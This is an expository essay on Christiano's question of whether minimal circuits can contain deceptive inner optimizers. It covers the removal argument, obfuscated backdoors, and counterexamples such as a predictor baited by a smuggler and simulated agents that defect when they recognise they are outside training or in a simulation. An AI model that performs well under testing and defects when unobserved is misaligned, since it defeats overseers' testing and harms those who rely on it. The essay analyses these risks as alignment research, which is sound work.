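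A *downstream optimizer* performs well at the task only as a means to another objective. Christiano's example is a system that predicts well in order to survive, since survival helps with almost any objective. The power-station forecaster is another example. A system can be a downstream optimizer without representing the fact that it is being selected. A robot whose objective is to fill its dust bag will vacuum the floor as long as that is the easiest source of dust, but will switch to the soil of a potted plant if that is easier.

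He did not think the distinction was sharp, and real systems could mix the two. In the paper's general scheme, the proxy and the intended objective can also share a common cause, which the optimizer brings about to achieve the proxy.

Christiano said that the arguments in his post plausibly applied only to downstream daemons. Those arguments depend on removing the reasoning that leads a circuit to do the task. An upstream optimizer has no such reasoning to remove, because it pursues the stand-in for its own sake. Replacing the stand-in with the intended objective would add reasoning, since the circuit would have to compute how food contributes to fitness. Minimality therefore disfavours downstream optimizers and may favour upstream ones.

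Christiano had always thought upstream daemons much more likely than downstream ones, but also much easier to deal with. The natural response is to test a system in a broad range of situations similar to those that matter, and to retrain it when the stand-in objective diverges from the intended one. He expected to keep retraining systems so that they never faced a very large change at once. An upstream daemon does not try to defeat the tests, whereas a downstream one has a motive to look for the first chance to defect unnoticed. Its defection may be triggered by its own growing ability to seize control, a situation testers cannot easily reproduce in advance.

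Others doubted that upstream daemons were so manageable. Wei Dai noted that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, seemed mostly concerned with them. Christiano replied that people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. If they stayed upstream, he found it hard to be so pessimistic about wider testing. Wei Dai gave another reason for pessimism: developers might not know what to do after a failed test, and a less careful project could overtake them in the meantime.

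One commenter thought that a daemon's goal stays the same and that heavier optimization makes it diverge from the task. He objected that describing daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream makes it sound as though their goal changes. Another proposed that an upstream optimizer might infer that its operators would shut it down if they knew its goal, and begin performing the task to survive. It would then be downstream with its original goal. If that can happen, evidence that a minimal circuit contains only an upstream optimizer is less reassuring, particularly if the circuit keeps learning while it runs.

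### Measuring how goal-directed a circuit is

Two formal measures are meant to identify when a goal explains a system's behaviour, and neither depends on finding a search inside the system. Both draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it.

Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of description. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is a goal together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the devices under consideration, and $M_g$ the same average over agents. If devices and agents are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

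$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{outputs})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from the cell in front of it and its previous move, while an agent heads for one of the balloons. Suppose the triangle is already facing right and moves ten cells straight towards the red balloon without reaching it. The cell in front is empty before every move, and the other balloons are all directly behind the triangle. Each goal starts with a probability of 1/4. Averaged over all possible error rates, ten correct moves in a row have a probability of 1/11, so $M_g$ is about 1/44. For a device, if every mixture of the four moves is equally likely, ten identical moves have an average probability of 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 87%.

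A rolling ball might do the same. The figure is high because this collection of devices gives no extra weight to simple rules such as "keep going". Orseau and colleagues also consider weighting devices by program length, which would make the ball easier to recognize as a device. But a program can contain a general planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits. If the weighting also penalizes a device's running time, everything may instead look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalized for the time spent planning. They suggest offsetting this by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal.

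Planning requires gates in a circuit, so this measure would need the same kind of correction. A more basic limit is that two goals that imply the same outputs on every observed input explain those outputs equally well, so the data do not change their relative probabilities. For a downstream optimizer that performs the task perfectly during training, the result would depend on prior assumptions about which goals are likely.

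MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random. For each level of success at $U$ that is possible, they take the most random way of behaving that achieves exactly that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing else. For a single choice $d$ among $k$ options after an observation $x$, the measure is

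$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi'(d\mid x)-\log\tfrac{1}{k}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour and $\Pi_U$ is the set of these most random behaviours. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. With several choices, the terms add up.

Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its behaviour has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. Any system also scores 0 with respect to a utility function it cannot affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too, because the measure depends on how systematic the behaviour is, not on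 its direction.

The hallway lamp shows that a minimal circuit can have a high score for a utility function other than the intended one, so the theorem cannot be that all such scores are low. The OR gate always makes the uniquely best choice for someone who wants the lamp lit whenever at least one switch is up, so it scores 0.69 for an unintended objective. MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system, which includes every circuit, gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough.

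They avoid this triviality by defining utility over chosen variables that exclude the system's actions. For the forecaster, one could choose the number of power stations built by 2050. This choice requires a causal model of how forecasts affect construction, and a low score would be evidence only about the variables included. Even then, an apparent goal may reflect a harmless choice among acceptable outcomes. In one experiment, they made a grid task easier by adding goal squares. The optimal policy's score for the stated goal fell, because reaching any of several squares is weaker evidence of intent. Its score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goals, much as the salesman's solver seems to have B as its goal.

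One of their theorems shows why the measure has trouble with downstream optimizers. If a system's choices can affect a distant variable only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the distant one. Suppose that during training, forecasts can affect the number of power stations only through their accuracy. Then the forecaster scores at least as high for accuracy as for the number of power stations, whatever it is searching for. The measure describes behaviour on a particular distribution of inputs, and the forecaster behaves well during training.

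A theorem could still use MEG if it specified a second distribution for the conditions after training, the variables to check, and a maximum score. That claim would be precise, but there is little reason to expect it to hold for every task, because minimality does not constrain outputs on inputs outside the task. The theorem would also need assumptions about the task. If $R$ rewards catastrophic outputs, the smallest circuit will produce them, and one participant in the original discussion conceded that excluding such cases requires a "very hard-to-state assumption" about $R$ and $D$. Christiano expected to need a further assumption that the task is "generic", to exclude tasks with an agent built into them, such as predicting an agent.

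In his post, he aims to compare circuits rather than score each one, by showing that for any daemon that solves a task, a smaller circuit solves it too.

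## The argument that the smallest circuit leaves the optimizer out

Christiano's conjecture rests on the idea that if a circuit reasons its way to the conclusion "do the task", a smaller circuit could start from that conclusion. *Open question* adds that the smaller circuit can then never decide not to do the task. The argument has five steps.

1. A circuit solves the task and contains an optimizer that does the task only as a means to an objective of its own.
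2. Some of the circuit's gates work out whether doing the task serves that objective.
3. On every input the task covers, these gates reach the same answer, so a constant "yes" can take their place.
4. With the constant in place, the other gates still solve the task.
5. The new circuit has fewer gates, so the original was not minimal.

In the electricity forecaster, 50,000 gates might compute an accurate 16-bit forecast and 1,000 more an inflated one. Another 6,000 might compute which of the two would lead to more new power stations, using any evidence in the input about whether engineers are still testing the network. Their output is a single bit, 1 for the accurate forecast and 0 for the inflated one. For each of the 16 forecast bits, one AND gate passes the accurate bit when the decision bit is 1, another passes the inflated bit when it is 0, and an OR gate combines the two results. With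 one NOT gate to invert the decision bit, this selector has 49 gates, and the whole circuit has 57,049.

If the task covers only inputs from testing, the decision is always 1. Once a designer wires in that 1, the first AND gate copies the accurate bit, the second always outputs 0, and the OR gate copies the first gate's output. The designer can therefore remove all 49 selector gates, the 6,000 gates that made the decision, and the 1,000 that computed the inflated forecast. The remaining 50,000 gates give the same forecasts as before on every input the task covers.

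The same deletion works for any gate whose output never changes on the task's inputs. An AND gate with one input fixed at 1 copies its other input, and one with an input fixed at 0 always outputs 0. OR and NOT gates simplify in similar ways, so the constants spread through the circuit and eliminate gates. A minimal circuit therefore contains no gate that gives the same output on all of the task's inputs, except perhaps where the circuit has to output a constant. This part of the argument is proven, and it rules out a hidden branch that activates only on a signal such as the factors of RSA-2048, provided that the signal never occurs in the task.

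### When the detour is cheaper

Some optimizers contain no gate that always gives the same output. For example, a forecaster might score many candidate forecasts by the number of power stations each would lead to. These scores change from day to day, so a constant can't replace them. A designer who wants to remove this objective has to replace it with the intended one, which also requires gates.

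Let $w$ be the number of gates that both circuits need, $d$ the number that the optimizer uses to get from its own objective to an output, and $b$ the number needed to build in the intended behaviour directly. The optimizer's circuit has $w+d$ gates and the replacement has $w+b$, so the replacement is smaller only if

$$d>b.$$

This probably holds for the forecaster. During testing, its forecasts affect construction only through their accuracy. Suppose the circuit estimates the error of each of 64 candidates and then uses 500 gates per candidate to turn the error into an expected number of power stations. A smaller error always means more power stations, because accurate networks stay in use. A circuit that compares the errors directly would pick the same forecast and save 32,000 gates.

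The inequality can also go the other way, as it may for the robot in *Risks from Learned Optimization* that vacuums floors to fill its dust bag. Suppose this robot chooses among routes across 100 squares, and its input for each square is an 8-bit dust reading and one bit that marks whether the square is floor. To count only dust from the floor, a circuit needs eight AND gates per square, or 800 in total, which block the reading unless the marker is 1. A circuit that aims to fill the bag adds up the readings without these gates, so it is 800 gates smaller. If no room in the task contains a potted plant, every marker is 1 and the two circuits choose the same routes. But a robot using the smaller circuit may vacuum up the soil the first time it encounters a plant.

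In this case, deleting constants works against the designers. The markers never change on the task's inputs, so the step that removes the hidden branch from the forecaster also removes the floor check from the robot. The robot is a downstream optimizer, the kind Christiano thought his argument might cover. The argument is therefore strongest against an optimizer that explicitly works out whether to cooperate, and weaker where a simple objective happens to produce the right behaviour on every input in the task.

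### The working part inside the optimizer

Christiano gave a second version of the argument, in which a daemon has to solve the task whatever else it does, so it contains a smaller circuit that solves the task. He called the question about minimal circuits an easy version of a more general problem, because the smallest circuit is the best possible result of any method for extracting what the daemon has worked out.

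Part of this is also easy to prove. If some wires inside a circuit carry a correct answer on every input the task covers, the gates that feed those wires already solve the task, and all the later gates are unnecessary. The proof is harder when no wires carry the answer in usable form, because the circuit then needs extra gates to translate or complete the answer.

Christiano credits an earlier post by Jessica Taylor with exploring this intuition, most likely *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* from February 2017. The post imagines an agent that wants to design a rocket that can reach Neptune. The agent can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a working rocket, but they could also fill it with robots that serve the aliens' own goals. Taylor found it strange that the agent should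 do better by thinking about how aliens think about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

She made this precise with a toy model. A rocket design is a string of bits, and it succeeds if a hash function, which scrambles strings unpredictably, turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. A design is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. The agent cares most about success but prefers a harmless rocket to a treacherous one, while the aliens want the rocket to be treacherous. The aliens know one successful design of each kind, and the agent knows neither. The agent would need about $2^{100}$ attempts to find a successful design by trial and error, but it can check one with a single hash evaluation. The aliens send the treacherous design, and the agent checks the hash and accepts it.

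If the agent could see what the aliens know, it would pick the harmless design and ignore their message. Taylor thought the agent should in principle be able to learn everything the aliens know, since it is running the simulation.

A minimal circuit avoids the problem in this model. The designs don't depend on any input, so the circuit can simply contain the harmless one, with no aliens and no hashing. If every input posed a new puzzle, the circuit would have to solve each one. Even then, if the aliens had found both kinds of design, it would be easy to make a smaller circuit that outputs the harmless one and leaves out the gates that choose between them. If the aliens only ever worked out treacherous designs, they would be harder to replace, because the harmless design would not be anywhere in their computation.

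Taylor thought her idea could fail mainly if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to reason about some facts unrelated to those agents. Twelve days later, in *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* (2017), she wrote that her earlier claim was probably true in some cases but not in all. She now expected maximally efficient agents to contain daemons and to spend part of their resources on defending themselves.

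In that post she models an agent as a hierarchy of goals and subgoals, where the goal can become corrupted at every level. Better protection at every level might take many more resources. If each of ten levels adds 10% to the resources needed for everything below it, the whole system needs about 2.6 times as many. One commenter doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons, and noted that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

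Neither post proves anything about circuits. The later post is about agents that create subagents as they work, whereas the removal argument compares finished circuits. That post is most relevant to circuits that run their own search, which is where Hubinger later looked for a way around the argument.

### How little an optimizer might add

The argument applies easily to the forecaster because its decision uses 6,000 gates, but a decision could use far fewer. The optimizer might have the conclusion "do the task" built in and reconsider only when a particular 20-bit pattern appears in the input. Recognising the pattern takes at most 20 gates, and four more can use the result to reverse an output bit. These 24 gates would add about 0.05% to a circuit of 50,000 gates.

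An exactly minimal circuit can't contain this trigger if the pattern never occurs in the task, because the gate that signals a match would never change its output and could be removed. But a selection process that allows one surplus gate in a thousand would leave enough surplus gates for two such triggers. The removal argument therefore gives much less assurance about circuits that are small but not minimal, which are the only kind anyone is likely to find for a hard task.

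Twenty-four gates can't plan anything, so a real optimizer would also need a planner and an objective. It might be able to use a planner that the task already requires. Suppose the task is to schedule deliveries in a city, which requires a circuit that can plan. The same planning gates could serve a different objective when conditions change, and the circuit would need extra gates only for that objective and for switching to it. Removing those extra gates would make the circuit only slightly smaller.

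Eli applied the idea of cutting out the problematic agency to human beings, treating reproductive fitness as the problem to solve. He asked whether one could cut away everything in a person that isn't solving that problem and end up with something smaller. It is hard to say what this would remove, because people use the same perception, memory and planning to raise children as they do to write novels.

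The argument may also prove too much, because it would remove any optimizing part, whether or not anyone wanted it. In the discussion of Christiano's question, someone imagined a process that honestly tries to predict accurately with as little computation as possible. The parts that look for efficient ways to predict seem just as removable as a daemon's scheming, since one could wait until the process had settled on a way of predicting, keep that, and discard the rest.

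The same commenter suggested that those parts let the process adapt to many environments, which should require extra gates. In a stable environment, they would eventually stop altering the rest of the circuit, and one could then remove them. But if the task itself covers many environments, what the adaptive parts do depends on the input, so no constant can replace them. This also explains why the argument does not apply to the circuit that must find the shortest of ten routes, since the result of its search varies with the road lengths.

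The argument therefore rules out optimization whose result is the same every time, whatever the objective. Excluding unintended objectives in particular would also require showing that $d>b$ whenever the optimization has to stay in the circuit, and counting gates doesn't guarantee this.

### An analogous argument for a speed prior

In July 2018, Abram Demski tried a similar argument for a speed prior that adds program length to the logarithm of running time. He called the argument "very fake" and hoped it might inspire real mathematics later.

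Demski assumed that there are only two ways to be intelligent. A program can search all the possibilities by brute force, or it can contain knowledge that narrows the search, with each bit of knowledge halving the time. Suppose that the solution to a problem is a string of $n$ bits. A program that simply contains the solution pays about $n$ bits for its length. A brute-force search may have to try $2^n$ strings, so it pays $\log_2 2^n=n$ for its time. A search with $k$ bits of built-in knowledge pays

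$$k+\log_2 2^{\,n-k}=n.$$

All three have the same length, apart from the fixed length of the search program itself, so an optimizer has no advantage over the solution it would find. Demski concluded only that an optimizer is at most as likely as the direct solution, and admitted that this might be "a rather sad conclusion". The conclusion also covers only one optimizer at a time. If many different optimizers were each almost as likely as the direct solution, their combined probability could still exceed that of the direct solution.

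A commenter objected to the assumption by pointing to systems of linear equations. Trying every possible answer takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Gaussian elimination, which subtracts equations from one another to eliminate one unknown at a time, takes only polynomial time, and a short program can do it for systems of any size. For 10,000 unknowns that are each 0 or 1, writing down the answer takes 10,000 bits. Elimination takes roughly $10{,}000^3=10^{12}$ steps, for a time penalty of about 40 bits, and the program might be 1,000 bits long. If the equations are given, the program and time penalty total about 1,040 bits, far less than storing the answer.

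The commenter thought the assumption was more plausible for NP-hard problems, where nobody knows a shortcut of this kind, but doubted that those problems are a good model of intelligence. If they were, any intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and people could build one only by brute force.

Demski acknowledged that many fast algorithms optimize well, but simply assumed that none of them is intelligent in a worrying way. He suggested that the danger might come from kinds of intelligence that don't look like search. Optimizers of those kinds could outperform any direct solution the outer search was likely to find.

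Counting gates avoids the tie when there is only one problem to solve, because a stored answer needs no gates to derive it. If the equations vary with the input, a circuit that carries out elimination is far smaller than a lookup table. Elimination isn't a daemon, but it shows that a general method can need far fewer gates than stored answers, so Demski's assumption can't support the removal argument.

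### Why a proof can't simply do the cutting

The natural way for Christiano to prove his conjecture would be to find a method that turns any circuit containing a daemon into a smaller one for the same task. He saw that no efficient method could always work, because the parts of a circuit may be entangled in extremely complicated ways, and someone might even have obfuscated the daemon cryptographically.

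*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012) describes an obfuscator as a compiler that rewrites a program to keep its function but be "unintelligible" in some sense. The most natural sense is that the code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running the program. Barak and colleagues proved that no general obfuscator can achieve this. They constructed programs whose source code anyone can recover from any other program with the same function, but nobody can efficiently work out from inputs and outputs alone.

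They also proposed a weaker goal, an indistinguishability obfuscator, which turns a circuit into another that computes the same function. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) report in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an efficient obfuscator of this kind in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard.

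Obfuscation makes it easy to hide an idle optimizer. Suppose the forecaster's decision bit is 1 on every input, not just during testing. The full circuit of 57,049 gates then computes the same function as the honest 50,000-gate forecaster. If we add 7,049 useless gates to the honest forecaster to make the circuits the same size, and then obfuscate both, no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. An efficient procedure that reliably found the decision gates in the full circuit and reported none in the honest one would tell them apart, so no such procedure exists.

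A circuit can be hard to trim even if nobody has deliberately obfuscated it. Replacing a gate whose output never changes with a constant would shrink the circuit, but deciding whether a given gate ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, so a designer may have no efficient way to find such gates.

None of this makes the conjecture false, because it requires only that a smaller circuit exists, not that anyone can find it efficiently. If someone obfuscated a daemon, they started from a plain circuit. Obfuscation adds gates, so the plain circuit is smaller, and the removal argument applies to it. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one participant gave this as a reason to think that the conjecture is true. But a proof can't just treat obfuscated circuits as a special case, because they are only one example of tangled circuits, and others may never have had a plain original.

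Someone might instead prove that a smaller circuit must exist without showing how to find it. Shannon used a counting argument in this way to prove that almost all functions need large circuits, without identifying any such function. Trying every smaller circuit in turn would also be a way to find one, but someone would still have to prove that the search succeeds. *Open question* offers no such proof, and Christiano wrote that obfuscation ruled out most of the obvious strategies.

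### The smallest circuit as an obfuscator

It can be impossible to tell from a minimal circuit which circuit it came from. Barak and colleagues show in one line that indistinguishability obfuscators exist if efficiency doesn't matter. Their obfuscator takes a circuit and outputs the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Two circuits of equal size and function therefore produce the same output, so the output doesn't reveal which of them was the input.

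Their construction keeps the original size, but the same reasoning applies to the alphabetically first of the *smallest* circuits, since that choice also depends only on the function being computed. Replacing a circuit with this one is therefore a form of indistinguishability obfuscation, though it is far too slow to be practical.

It follows that if a daemon and an honest predictor compute exactly the same function, they have the same canonical minimal circuit. Nobody could tell from that circuit whether the original had an objective of its own.

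Some minimal circuits are still easy to read, such as those for parity, which consist of four-gate blocks. Barak and colleagues also showed that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, applied to suitably padded circuits, hides the difference between any two circuits essentially as well as any other obfuscator whose output size depends only on the input's size. Their own slow construction, which chooses a canonical circuit, meets that condition, so it hides no more in this sense than an efficient obfuscator could.

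These results concern circuits that agree on every input. A deceptive forecaster and an honest one agree during testing but differ afterwards, so they compute different functions and have different minimal circuits. If an engineer replaced the deceptive forecaster with the smallest circuit for its exact function, the new circuit would be just as deceptive. Christiano's task requires only a certain score, and circuits that compute many different functions may reach it. The smallest of these may compute a different function from the original circuit, and the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees nothing about circuits that compute different functions.

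### Detecting a change that almost never shows

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* is the closest formal work to this problem, and studies functions that differ on very few inputs. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Christiano and colleagues study whether someone with the model's full description and one suspicious input can tell if that input contains the trigger.

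They define success by a game. An attacker chooses a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$. Chance then draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$. The attacker chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from $f$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$:

$$f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*),\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon.$$

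A defender receives, with equal probability, either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could also choose which of the two functions to call the original, and the defender might then have no way to tell the two cases apart.

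If the defender has unlimited computing power, the answer depends almost entirely on how varied the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the function under suspicion and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. A sample of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs will probably miss every point where the function was altered. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the function's own answer.

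For circuits, this defence can be extremely reliable. With 100 input bits and at most 30,000 gates, there are about $2^{960{,}000}$ circuits, so the VC dimension is at most about 960,000. If all inputs are equally likely and the attacker changes the answer on only one of them, $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-100}$. The probability of failure is then around $10^{-24}$, up to the constant factor.

The result changes when the defender's computation is limited. Assuming one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time strategy can defend the class of polynomial-size circuits. Their attacker starts with an obfuscated circuit for a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. In the altered version, the attacker uses a modified key that can't be used to compute the correct answer at the trigger, and writes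 in a wrong answer there. A defender who can't undo the obfuscation can't efficiently recognise the trigger or check the answer there, and can do only negligibly better than guessing.

Some simpler classes are defendable. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, the class also has an efficient defence, because the defender can use the learned function to make predictions. In a model where programs can consult a random function, some classes have an efficient defence but no efficient learning algorithm. Decision trees, which reach an answer by checking one input bit at a time, allow a quick defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender follows the input through the tree and flags it if its path is unusually long. If the trigger followed short paths in both the original and the altered tree, many other inputs would follow them too, and the trees would disagree too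 often. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million takes a path of 30 or more checks, so false alarms are rare.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Their negative result for the class of all polynomial-size circuits also doesn't settle whether minimal circuits are, because the attacker uses obfuscated circuits, which may be much larger than necessary. Simply replacing the obfuscated circuit with the canonical minimal circuit doesn't work, because one step of the proof needs an obfuscator that runs in polynomial time.

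The favourable results assume that the trigger is random, which limits what they show about inner optimizers. A downstream optimizer would defect when it had a good chance of success, and those occasions need not be a random sample of the inputs.

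## Tasks that require predicting an agent

The removal argument applies only to an optimizer that isn't needed for the task. If the task is to predict what an agent will do, the smallest circuit may have to contain a model of that agent, including its goals. The example in *Open question*, predicting Christiano's own behaviour, is such a task. Several people who replied to the post built counterexamples from similar tasks.

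In the simplest counterexample, a circuit receives a description of a Turing machine, a basic formal model of a computer, written in $10^{100}$ symbols. The circuit has to output the machine's first $10^{100}$ configurations, a complete record of its state at each step. One possible input describes a machine that simulates a human being, and the smallest circuit has to simulate that person to produce the correct output. The commenter who raised this example was supporting Christiano's view that a theorem would have to exclude such tasks.

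This circuit only records what the simulated person does, so it is not dangerous in itself. The other counterexamples describe how an agent inside a predictor could harm the people who rely on the predictions.

### An opponent who prepares for later games

One commenter argued that a circuit trained to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games already contains an adversarial agent. The commenter anticipated the objection that this is unfair because anyone who asks for a model of an adversary should expect to get one, but replied that it would still be a problem for alignment.

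To meet the objection, the commenter added two assumptions: the later games differ from the training games, and the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent therefore simulates a different agent and plays that agent's moves. The simulated agent looks for a strategy whose best response is as easy as possible to exploit. If $B(s)$ is the best response to strategy $s$, and $u(t,r)$ is the opponent's gain from playing $t$ against $r$, the simulated agent picks

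$$s^*=\arg\max_s\,\max_t\,u(t,B(s)).$$

For example, a smuggler lands a cargo at one of three harbours each night, and customs has one patrol boat. A cargo that gets through is worth 2, 5 or 9, depending on the harbour, and an intercepted cargo costs the smuggler 1. Which harbour has which value changes nightly, and the circuit receives this assignment as input. Customs sends the boat wherever the circuit predicts a landing.

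1. The smuggler considers where each habit would draw the boat. If it goes to the most valuable harbour, he can later earn at most 5 elsewhere. If it goes to one of the other two, he can earn 9. He settles on the least valuable harbour.
2. For 100 nights of training he lands there, and loses 100 in all. The circuit learns to predict every landing.
3. Training ends, and he moves to the most valuable harbour. The circuit still predicts the least valuable one, so the boat goes there. He recovers his losses in 12 nights.

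In this game, finding the bait only requires comparing three numbers. A game as complicated as chess may have no such shortcut, and the circuit might have to run the whole search for bait in each new position. It would then keep finding bait in the later games. Another predictor might also fail on unfamiliar games, but its errors would not particularly tend to help the opponent.

The optimizer in this circuit is a copy of the character that the smuggler plays during training. The circuit leaves out the rest of the smuggler, including his plan to drop the character, because that plan never affects a landing in the training data. A larger circuit that modelled the whole smuggler would have predicted the switch, but the training data give no reason to prefer it to the many other larger circuits that predict no switch or the wrong one. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore doesn't prevent the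 harm, but most other ways of choosing a circuit wouldn't either.

Customs could change the task by retraining the circuit every night, which would reveal the new pattern after the first few losses. They could also keep the end of training secret. The smuggler would then have to guess when to switch, and he would lose another cargo each night he kept pretending.

### Time left over after the answer

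Another commenter added a time limit to Christiano's example. The circuit has to predict how Christiano will reply to an input if he has $n$ steps to think about it, where $n$ can be any whole number up to $k$. The circuit can do this by chaining together $k$ simulators, each of which advances the state of his mind by one step. A selector then picks out the answer he had reached at step $n$. The commenter noticed that the circuit would be smaller if it had no selector and always output the answer from the last step.

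Suppose $k$ is 10, each simulator takes a million gates, and an answer is 1,000 bits long. The number $n$ is encoded on ten wires, of which only the $n$-th carries a 1. For each bit of the answer, the selector needs ten AND gates to block every step but the chosen one and nine OR gates to combine the results. The selector therefore takes 19,000 gates, which increases the whole circuit from 10,000,000 gates to 10,019,000.

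If $n$ is 3, both circuits still simulate all ten steps. The selector ignores steps four to ten, but the smaller circuit outputs whatever the simulated Christiano says after step ten. He can change his answer during the seven extra steps, which run on seven million gates.

The smaller circuit solves the task only if the agent commits to not using the extra steps to change its output on any input that could occur in training. But if the agent can reliably recognise an input that would never occur in training, it can use the extra steps to pursue a plan of its own.

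One objection is that the circuit could use a single simulator and output the simulated person's answer after one step. If his tenth answer has to match his answer at every step from one to ten, it also matches his first, so a million gates are enough. This objection is correct if he doesn't know $n$. But if $n$ is part of the input he reads, he can think for seven steps when $n$ is 7 and then keep the same answer for the other three. His answer can now depend on $n$, so one step is no longer enough, and he has time left over whenever $n$ is below ten.

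In this version, the simulated person replaces the selector by holding his answer after step $n$, which may also take gates. A circuit with a selector could omit any gates used only for this. The selector has 19,000 gates, or 1,900 per step, so if holding the answer takes more than 1,900 gates in each simulator, the circuit with the selector is smaller and the counterexample fails.

The commenter also considered removing the part of the person that checks whether an input could come from training. The check always gives the same result within the task, so the removal argument seems to apply. But the commenter suggested that if the person is a neural network, the check may not be a separate part. Its neurons would also contribute to other results, and their contribution would look like noise on the task's inputs. This could make the check hard to delete, but as with obfuscated circuits, a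 smaller circuit could exist even if nobody knew how to find it. There is also no proof that a chain of complete simulators is close to the smallest way to predict a person's answers.

The commenter generalized this to tasks that require a circuit to simulate an agent for some inputs but not for others. If the agent can pass its input through unchanged whenever the task doesn't need it, the circuit can save gates by leaving the agent connected all the time. The agent then also controls the output on inputs that didn't require simulating it.

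If the circuit without the selector is the smallest, minimality causes the harm here. As long as the simulators are accurate, the circuit with the selector gives the answer the real person would give at step $n$, even on unfamiliar inputs. Minimizing the number of gates removes the selector, and this guarantee with it. The case may therefore be an example of what Christiano asked about in 2021, deception that results from the search for small circuits itself.

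It also conflicts with the hope, raised in a later discussion, that the smallest circuit that gives good advice is smaller than any circuit that gives good advice and later betrays its users. If that were true, there should be a range of sizes at which a model is useful and still safe. In the example above, the circuit that can betray its users is smaller, with 10,000,000 gates compared with 10,019,000 for the safe one.

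The problem disappears if every question allows exactly ten steps, because the simulated person then has no time left over and the circuit needs no selector. The smaller circuit is also as reliable as the larger one if the simulated person holds his answer on every input, familiar or not.

### Detailed people in a crude room

A third commenter imagined a circuit that predicts what happens in a room full of people. The fastest such circuit would almost certainly devote more of its computation to the people than to the chairs and desks, but the commenter wasn't sure whether this counted as a daemon.

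Suppose the room contains four people and forty pieces of furniture. Modeling each person takes a million gates. A detailed model of a piece of furniture takes 10,000 gates and a crude one takes 100. Using the crude models shrinks the circuit by 9%, from 4,400,000 gates to 4,004,000. If the score depends only on what the people say and do, the smaller circuit may be just as accurate.

The people in the circuit might notice that their surroundings are simplified, however. Suppose one of them opens a desk drawer and finds that it has no inside. If she cries out, the prediction is wrong, because the real woman would have found pens in the drawer and taken one. A circuit that makes this mistake too often fails the task. If she carries on as though nothing had happened, the circuit passes even with the crude drawer. She now has evidence that she is in a simulation, and could wait to do anything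 unusual until someone seems to be relying on the circuit for an important decision.

A game in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* shows why it matters whether a simulated agent can react to being in a simulation. Alice can decline to play and get nothing, or trust a partner who acts through an AI program. If the program cooperates, both sides gain 25. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and the partner gains 150. Alice can also pay 7 to simulate the program first and then trust the partner only if it cooperates, which leaves her with 18 when the program is cooperative. The paper assumes that the program either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't act on that knowledge. Without that assumption, the program could cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards, and Alice would lose 107.

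The woman in the crude room is a copy of a real person, but no real person has ever been in her situation, so her behaviour after she opens the drawer doesn't predict anything. The clue exists because the circuit is minimal, since a more detailed room would not have given her one. Any motive to exploit the discovery would have to come from the person the circuit copies, not from minimality.

Requiring the smallest circuit might also remove her ability to notice. If her suspicion never changes what she says or does on the task's inputs, the gates that produce it are unnecessary, and a smaller circuit might simply give her the belief that the drawer contains pens. The danger remains only if the task also needs the gates she would use to become suspicious. As with the spare steps, nobody has shown that this is true of a minimal circuit.

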